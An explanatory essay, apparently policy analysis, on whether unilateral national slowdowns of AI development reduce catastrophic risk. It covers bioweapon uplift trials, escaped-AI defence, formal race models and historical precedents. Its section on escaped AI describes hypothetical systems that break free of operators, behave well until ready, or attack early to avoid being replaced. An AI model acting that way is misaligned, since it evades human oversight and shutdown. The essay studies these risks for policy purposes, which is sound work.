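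The result provides only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI tended to get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They also grew the cells successfully more often (68.8% versus 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

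The trial also ran from June to August 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Anyone can now download a stronger model, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. The trial's models ran without safety classifiers, so in that respect they resembled an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than a real attack in one way, because a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention.

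Anthropic's later risk classifications suggest greater danger. The company has a lower threshold for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. These are precautionary judgements by the developer, and they are weaker evidence of what a beginner can do in a laboratory than a trial is.

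In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon usually have careers and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. He fears that AI will change this by giving an expert's ability to anyone with a grudge. In a passage of the essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says attacks probably won't happen as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk over a few years of one with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

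Even a good defence may fail if there are many attempts. One that stops each attack with 90% probability still has a 65% chance of letting at least one of ten independent attacks through. A halt in domestic AI development would delay some of AI's help with drug design, but a government could still screen DNA orders or buy masks, and those measures would protect people whether the attacker used a domestic or a foreign model.

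### AI that escapes control

If a foreign developer's AI escaped its operators and spread across the world's computers, well-behaved AI might be able to find it, lock it out and shut it down. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that if this worked, countries would have less need for pauses and other difficult agreements. The defending AI would have to be trustworthy, act in time, and be either more capable than the escaped system or better placed.

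A domestic lead helps most with the capability of the defending AI systems, but their number matters too. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than humans could still threaten humanity if they came to outnumber people and control more resources. By the same reasoning, a defender with more chips has an advantage because it can run more AI systems, and the United States has far more chips than China. A defending AI may also have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

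However, the people who run a defending AI have to obey the law, while an escaped system can break into servers and pay people with stolen money. If the police run the defending AI, it can act only on their own territory and only after a crime. An army can act abroad, but attacking computers in another country to stop the escaped system may be an act of war. The system's owner might refuse permission for the attack because they see no danger or because they want the AI to take over.

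The Effective Altruism Forum post adds that defenders have to succeed in every domain where an AI's victory would be enough for a takeover. If an escaped AI could threaten humanity with an exceptionally deadly pathogen, even perfect cyber defence would not protect people from it. Containing an escaped AI therefore depends partly on biological defence, where a lead in AI helps least.

Making a defending AI trustworthy is harder than making it capable. A system able to hunt another AI across the internet would be roughly as dangerous as its target if it misbehaved. Amodei warns that developers across the industry use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that all AI systems may derive from a few base models. Distillation could make this worse by passing an American model's flaws on to Chinese ones. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*,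 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio points out that people who dismiss the risk cannot offer a method that demonstrably controls even current advanced systems. In METR's view, Anthropic's models are low-risk mainly because their capability is limited, but a defending AI has to be highly capable.

A lead could provide time to solve this. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes a government that cares about alignment, and they see little sign of one in Washington. Aschenbrenner's plan also implies that the leader must slow down at some point, since a lead doesn't make the defender more trustworthy unless the leader uses it for safety work.

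The time a defender has depends on how the escape unfolds. In a slow takeover, the system behaves well while it becomes established in companies and armed forces, and attacks only when it is ready, so the main difficulty is detecting the threat. In a fast takeover, a weaker system attacks early, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it, and uses whatever vulnerabilities it can find. Software patches would help against the fast attack if users had already installed them.

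Once a rogue AI has spread around the world, the options for stopping it are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised "tool AI" that would fight the rogue AI. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that none was reliable. Of the three, only tool AI would clearly improve with a domestic lead in AI.

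Governments also need time to decide. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss possible responses and recommend one. Better models might supply the facts sooner, but people would still have to agree on what to do.

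*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a more optimistic RAND paper, according to which engineers can "design practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Such safeguards would be very valuable because they would also protect against a hostile state or a company that tried to seize power with obedient AI.

Others think nobody can defend against superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour, who want every country to ban it, call it an "enemy from within". The essay Keep The Future Human also predicts that people will not control it. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. They think people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent. PauseAI argues that defenders cannot prepare for technologies that only the attacker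 is clever enough to invent.

These arguments rely heavily on analogy and on the definition of superintelligence. They don't prove that every defence would fail, but no one has shown that any would work, and nobody can safely test this. A capable and trustworthy defender plausibly helps against systems only slightly beyond today's. A lead of a few months is worth less against a more powerful escaped system.

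The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In one thought experiment, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Even if almost everybody refrained, a tiny share of billions of people would be enough to destroy many cities. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world greatly strengthens preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true.

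If engineered pathogens or escaped superintelligence are what Bostrom calls "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, a country's lead in AI will not protect it once the technology has spread. Restraint by one country can only delay the danger, because someone else can develop the same technology later. The length of the delay depends on how much other countries rely on the leader's work. Bostrom's remedies are also dangerous, because a state able to prevent every crime involving these technologies could also oppress its citizens.

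### Hostile states

Bostrom also considers a technology that would let whoever strikes first win safely, so that even governments with no wish for war would feel pressure to attack. Many people fear that AI will be such a technology. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. A smaller lead might still deter an attack by making it likely to fail or by making retaliation more damaging. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power. Amodei warns that if China led instead, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

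Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts this military value more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what kind of lead it needs. One country might have the best model while another has more robots or better military software. Drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which a higher test score doesn't provide. To matter in war, an advantage would have to work outside a test, defeat the other side's countermeasures and outlast the next model release.

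Bauschard's example of what would count is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. By this standard, the evidence for a useful lead is strongest in cybersecurity, where testers have measured large differences in what American and Chinese models can do to a target. The passage Bauschard quotes contains no comparable evidence for the argument about drones.

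New weapons also take a long time to reach soldiers. Rendall and colleagues note sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. If that takes years, a lead of a few months in models alone will often disappear before it changes the balance of forces. China would also need time to turn a lead into weapons if a short American halt let its models get slightly ahead. A long halt would be far more dangerous, because China could build up its models, chips and factories together.

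Analysts disagree about how much AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Some fear that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence so good that a country's nuclear deterrent no longer worked. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could thwart these methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could fall behind in AI and still deter an invasion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if the winner of an AI race can't dominate everyone else, the losers may catch up in time.

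A large lead could even provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. To China, an overwhelming American lead could look like "a closing window". Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they doubt that governments currently believe in superintelligence enough to start one over AI.

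Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed to turn this danger into a source of stability. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centers. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to try. One reason for the proposal is that officials in a race might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

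Under this scheme, a country stays safe by being able to see what a rival is building and damage it, so even a state with weaker models can deter the leader. In principle, a country could limit AI at home and still threaten dangerous projects abroad, but it would need strong cyber forces, which may depend on strong models.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about the changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Deterrence requires each side to know what the other won't tolerate and to notice when a rival crosses that line. A dangerous AI training run is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it can look much like a training run for an ordinary product.

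Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". They concede that either country might take the risk if the rival's AI was evidently improving itself at an accelerating rate, but by then there might be very little time to act. Sabotage would also come too late if the system had already escaped or somebody had copied its weights.

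The table compares these threats with software flaws, the threat against which defensive AI works best.

| Threat | Does a domestic lead supply the defence? | Can people deploy it within a few months? | What if it fails once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Largely, by finding flaws first | Partly; many users install repairs late | Usually limited damage, though attacks on infrastructure could be severe |
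| Biological weapons | Only a small part, mainly warning and vaccine design | No, unless preparation began much earlier | An outbreak that could kill millions |
| Escaped AI near today's ability | Partly, if the defending AI is trustworthy | Only if somebody notices early | The system gains time to copy itself and spread |
| Escaped superintelligence | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly permanent loss of control |
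| Hostile state | Only where the lead becomes a working military capability | Perhaps for cyber operations; new weapons take years | War, possibly nuclear |

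## What do mathematical models say about slowing down alone?

If a country slows its AI development alone, its own AI should become safer, but a less careful rival may finish first. Several researchers have built mathematical models to work out which effect is larger. These models can show what one must assume to conclude that slowing down alone raises or lowers the total risk. They can't show how dangerous AI is or how much China depends on American work, because the modeller has to supply those numbers.

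### How competition reduces caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for every team.

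A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the cost. This gives

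s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or hate them more, and take more when skill matters more than haste (a large μ).

Oddly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Haste matters more (μ = 1) | Skill matters more (μ = 2) |
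|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the other team. A larger lead therefore allows more safety. When e = 0.5, the leader can be completely safe with half the lead it would need when e = 1.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises this model to countries and adds luck. In the special case without luck, a follower with full enmity takes no precautions. If the leader then gave up more speed than its lead was worth, the follower would win and cause a disaster for certain. This result supports the objection to domestic limits, but it also means that a leader can slow down alone without losing, as long as it gives up no more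 speed than its lead is worth.

With luck included, a country's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−mk))

where k is its advantage in performance (capability minus safety) and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If k is 0.5, the stronger country wins 62% of the time when m = 1 and 99% of the time when m = 10. Risk generally rises with m, because a country has more reason to cut corners when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

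The development of the atomic bomb illustrates this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. American spending on speed then rose sharply, and the project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. (The team's calculations had shown this to be improbable.)

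Luck also affects whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this knowledge makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. A country that learns it is far behind may stop competing, but two countries that learn they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was behind and America built missiles quickly, so that by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

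AI today has some features of the more dangerous case. On public tests, released Chinese models are only a few months behind. Developers are also improving a method they already understand, a condition Emery-Xu and colleagues associate with high decisiveness. But the leading companies have unreleased models, so some information about the race remains private.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's development cause harm as well, both countries take fewer precautions, because each still bears the full burden of its own caution but that caution now removes only part of the danger. If one country minds disasters less, its rival also cuts precautions in order to keep up.

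The follower's distance behind the leader can matter as much as its attitude. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, refrains from using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Slowing down alone could therefore be harmless for some time and then suddenly dangerous, so it matters how long catching up takes. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu can't be used to estimate this because they fix each side's capability in advance, so the follower learns nothing from the leader.

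### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds diffusion. Each month the follower advances by an amount a through its own research, and also closes a share δ of the gap G by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The follower's own research closes the same amount every month. Diffusion closes a share of whatever gap remains, so it fades as the follower gets closer. If the gap is G₀ on the day of the halt, then t months later it is

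G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × exp(−δt) − a/δ

To find the catch-up time T*, set G(t) to zero. This gives exp(δT*) = 1 + δG₀/a. Writing u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, the result is

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

The lead is shorter than this. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at speed a + δG₀, so at that speed it would cover the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is the lead. Dividing catch-up time by the lead gives

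T*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

The ratio is 1 without diffusion and rises with u. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or 80%, of the follower's progress. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the figure is 81%.

With these numbers, the follower at first closes the gap nearly five times as fast as its own research alone would. After six months, 31% of the gap remains. Closing it completely takes twelve months, twice as long as the lead alone would suggest.

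The total of 12 months is far less than the thirty it would take if all outside help stopped on the day of the halt. Applying the formula to other cases gives:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, 3-month lead | Catch-up time, 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 20% | 3.3 months | 6.7 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 6.0 months | 12.1 months |
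| 90% | 7.7 months | 15.4 months |

So the extra time is modest unless most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. It also depends on the size of the lead. Some late 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models about three months behind. With that lead, even if diffusion supplied 80% of the follower's progress, the follower would catch up only six months after the leader halted.

Gan calculated the 81% by taking both the lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and finding how much diffusion would make them consistent. The 81% is therefore not evidence that China depends on American AI, and anyone who doubts the 12-month estimate has no reason to accept the result. The group's range for the lead was four to eight months. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead implies 94% diffusion and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

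A leader can also slow down without halting. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes as long as ν is at least a. With 80% diffusion, a is a fifth of the follower's speed before the slowdown, so a leader could in principle slow to a fifth of its earlier pace and stay ahead. In the full model, a leader that normally uses half its computing power for capability research could keep its lead while using as little as 0.86%.

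But a leader that slows to the minimum speed needed to keep its lead ends up only just in front, and the follower would need little time to catch up. A government that wanted to pace development and still have time to react to a surprise abroad would have to go considerably faster than that minimum.

### What slowing down does to global risk

To calculate risk, Gan follows development from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes the leader 18 months. The monthly danger of a catastrophe or loss of control from each country's AI is

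λ = (h + k × speed) × exp(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model at its current capability, k × speed is the danger of training stronger ones, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal level cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. The follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader and never slows down.

Three-quarters of the total danger from the leader comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in its last three months. A leader going at full speed with no foreign competitor would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

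The table gives the global probability of catastrophe when the follower races, supposing that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side.

| What the leader does | Global probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all its computing power for customers | 71% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% |
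| Spends 0.85% on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 67% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% |
| Makes researchers use older models | 87% |

The last two policies are a risk ceiling and a rule that researchers must use models several months old. The ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger at a fixed limit, and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The rule reduces how much AI can speed up AI research. If the follower did not exist, the ceiling would cut the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule would cut it to 68%.

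When the leader has a follower, both policies slow the leader at the wrong time, because they have most effect late, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up in capability, but with much less safety knowledge. Because the leader takes longer to finish, the follower is also dangerous for longer. Under the ceiling, the chance that the leader's AI causes the first catastrophe falls from 67% to 49%, but the chance that the follower's does rises from 13% to 47%. The rule on older models has a similar effect, raising the follower's chance to 36%.

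An early pause avoids this problem. Both countries' models are still fairly safe at that point, and the leader gains safety knowledge that protects it later, when development becomes dangerous. It then restarts with more computing power and moves ahead again. Most of the benefit comes from the safety research. If the leader spends the same 12 months serving customers instead, the risk only falls from 80% to 71%, so a government that ordered a pause without specifying what companies should do during it might not gain much.

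The pause also uses up the entire lead, because the follower catches up just as the leader restarts. A leader that overestimated its lead by a month would fall behind. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best pause starts nearly 15 months in and leaves a risk of 49%, compared with 87% for racing.

In this model, a foreign competitor makes restraint much less effective. A coordinated slowdown at home could bring the risk down to 6% if there were no such competitor, with just 0.06% of computing power going to capability research. But a foreign competitor would overtake the leader after about 14 months. Halving the diffusion rate would give the leader more room, allowing it to pause for about 15 months and reducing the risk to 18%.

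### What if finishing first doesn't end the danger?

Everything in that table depends on the first country to finish ending the danger from the other, which Gan suggests it might do "through a defensive intervention". Gan states that this is an assumption of the model, not a result derived from it. It is an extreme form of the objection's claim about defensive AI, because the defence is complete and works immediately.

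That is much more than the evidence supports, even for software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason for doubt. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A lead of a few months looks more like the one-step lead.

If the follower instead carries on until it too reaches the end of the scale, racing gives a 99% probability of catastrophe, and the 12-month pause gives 94%. Pausing at home barely helps, but neither does winning. The result then depends mainly on how careful the follower is:

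| What the leader does | Follower learns safety half as fast as the leader | Follower learns equally fast | Follower learns half as fast but adopts half the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Spends 7.7% of computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

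If the leading country races, caution in the country behind it makes little difference, because neither has time to learn much about safety. Slowing down at home and being careful abroad work much better together than separately. On these figures, publishing safety research looks valuable even when it helps a rival, although some methods for making a model obedient would also help a hostile government use that model.

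Removing the assumption that the first finisher ends the danger also changes which policy is best for a country acting alone. Of the policies Gan tests, the slowest, which spends 0.85% of computing power on capability research, now has the lowest risk, at 67%. The leader takes 47 months to finish, and because there is less to copy, the follower takes about as long and has more time to learn about safety. If the first finisher does end the danger, this policy is much worse than a 12-month pause. The model therefore supports a long slowdown more strongly for someone who doubts that AI can provide a complete defence, provided that foreign progress depends on the leader as much as Gan assumes.

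These percentages depend on assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the lead and the catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the follower's slower safety learning is Gan's own assumption. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the global risk from a race between the two countries falls from 80% to 28%. The follower also moves along a fixed path, so it can't respond to the leader's restraint by slowing down too or by speeding up to take advantage. The model counts only catastrophes, so the table would show a success even if a hostile state finished first and used its AI to dominate everyone else.

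If both countries pause, neither loses ground. A 12-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 27%, barely below the 29% when the leader pauses alone, but a mutual pause can last longer without either country overtaking the other. At 24 months the risk is 7%, or 79% if the first country to finish doesn't end the danger. The main difficulty is cheating, which gets easier because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating ever faster, at increasing cost. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months adequate monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and a verified promise to do equal safety research extends it to 25.5. These time limits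 depend on illustrative values for what each government wants, but they suggest that a long pause, such as the five years in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would need cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

### Would fear of a catastrophe slow the race?

One might expect countries to hold back once the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. The model compares what a country gets if it is the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive tasks) with what it gets if its rival is first:

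First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage from a catastrophe, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe hits both countries whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a country compares the two. The country deploys as soon as V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

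Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. Each country will deploy once the AI is worth 2, even though deployment isn't worth the risk until the AI is worth 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". It gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

Nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race Tan describes, in which waiting offers no protection. Under deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking.

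Fear can even speed the race up. If a country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, worth D × (π_self − π_rival). With D = 100, and a 60% chance of safety at home against 50% abroad, the extra reason is worth 10, which is enough to make the country deploy at once. Tan thinks the heads of the major AI companies already reason this way. (If a country thought its rival's AI was safer, the term would be negative and fear would hold it back, but governments seldom think that about their rivals.)

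*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a far more hopeful conclusion. In its model, each of two countries either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe does harm of size C. C can be any size, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to a hated rival, whereas in Armstrong's model it never is.

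A country prefers to pause once C exceeds a threshold that depends on what its rival does. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a fairly small part. "Ahead" and "behind" mean a capability gap of 0.2, on a scale where racing adds 0.15 to a country's speed.

| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Always | C above 1.4 |
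| Level | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Behind | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). A country that is ahead will then pause out of self-interest, even though the one behind it races, because the leader can give up some speed and still have a 62% chance of winning.

If two countries are level and C = 5, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the result depends on trust. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes pausing easier. If luck matters twice as much, the 8.9 in the table falls to 2.2. This agrees with Emery-Xu's finding that less decisive races are safer.

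Tan's model and the model by Roussel and colleagues differ on whether holding back changes the chance of a catastrophe. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys immediately, with AI that is just as unsafe. In Roussel's model, a country that pauses may still win, and if it does, its AI is completely safe. Pausing against a racing rival of equal ability reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and a country that is ahead can reduce it to about 6%. If pausing lowers the risk at all, it is worthwhile when the catastrophe would be bad enough. If the pausing country had no chance of winning, no catastrophe would be bad enough to justify pausing in Roussel's model, which would then give the same answer as Tan's.

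Tan's assumption fits the last days of a very close race better than a decision made years earlier. Tan makes a similar distinction when discussing a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. That model covers the choice made before the race begins. A country with a lead of several months is between these two cases. Its rival can't deploy an equivalent system immediately, so waiting has some value, but less as the rival gets closer.

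Roussel and colleagues make assumptions that favor restraint. In their model, a country that pauses can still win the race, and one of them wins even if both pause, so the "pause" looks more like slow and perfectly safe development than a halt. They also assume that the race ends with the first winner, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If the loser carried on, as in the second version of Gan's model, a careful winner would remove much less of the danger.

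The paper argues that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, face the same question in a much simpler model. They score the outcome at 3 for each country if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, which is lower than the 2 that people who favour racing might give, because of the catastrophic risks. Since 1 is still better than 0, these scores imply that a country certain its rival would race should race too. They say they are unsure about that case, partly because extinction may be much worse than a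 rival's victory. If the score for a mutual race fell below 0, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Neither Tan's model nor Roussel's includes diffusion, and Gan's model of unilateral restraint has no follower that makes choices. A model with both features would probably make early restraint look somewhat better than Tan suggests, because a leader that held back would also delay its follower from having anything to deploy. The size of the improvement would depend on whether the follower used the extra time to make its AI safer or only to catch up.

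## What happened when a country restricted a technology alone?

The formal models depend on assumptions about how a rival behaves. Governments have restricted technologies on their own before, so there is some record of what rivals did. None of these cases closely matches a halt in AI development. Two involve AI companies, but both are recent, and neither lasted long enough to show much about foreign development.

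### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The military destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and Nixon confined biological research to defensive work such as vaccines. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) explains that officials doubted the weapons were much use to a country with nuclear ones. They also worried that American work would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale.

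The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, some on bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

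This is the best historical case for the objection to domestic limits, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty and then broke it for about two decades. It is weaker evidence that American restraint made things worse, because the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces the programme's expansion largely to scientists who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would matter in war. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American counterintelligence encouraged this mistake by feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. If Garthoff is right, the Soviet effort was partly a response to an American programme that didn't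 exist.

The ban weakened American defence less than one might expect. The Army's medical institute at Fort Detrick went on developing vaccines. An American arsenal would not have immunised anyone against Soviet plague. The United States could only have used it to threaten retaliation, which it could already do with nuclear weapons. The defenders' main weakness was that they didn't know what the Soviet Union was making. The most serious argument that the ban hurt defence is that offensive research might have helped them guess, but better intelligence would have helped far more.

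As with AI, the rival was a state and verification was weak. But Nixon gave up weapons that his own advisers thought nearly useless, while advanced AI is very valuable to companies and armies. Vaccine research can also continue without a weapons programme, whereas the same AI model can find a software flaw for an attacker or a defender. The ban left civilian biology alone, so Soviet scientists could keep reading American journals. A limit on AI that stopped frontier research itself would cut off more of what a rival learns.

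### Embryonic stem cells

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed, because creating a new line meant destroying an embryo. They could still legally create new lines with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, 2012) studied the effect through citations. Scientists cite the papers they build on, so the number of new papers citing a field's founding discoveries roughly measures how much work follows from them. The study compared citing papers from the United States with those from other countries, before and after 2001, and used papers from research areas the policy did not cover as a control.

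The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year building on the founding discoveries. After the policy, foreign scientists publish 200 and Americans 130. If the Americans had kept pace, they would also have published 200, so their output is 35% below that level. The control areas show whether American science had fallen behind in general, for reasons unrelated to stem cells.

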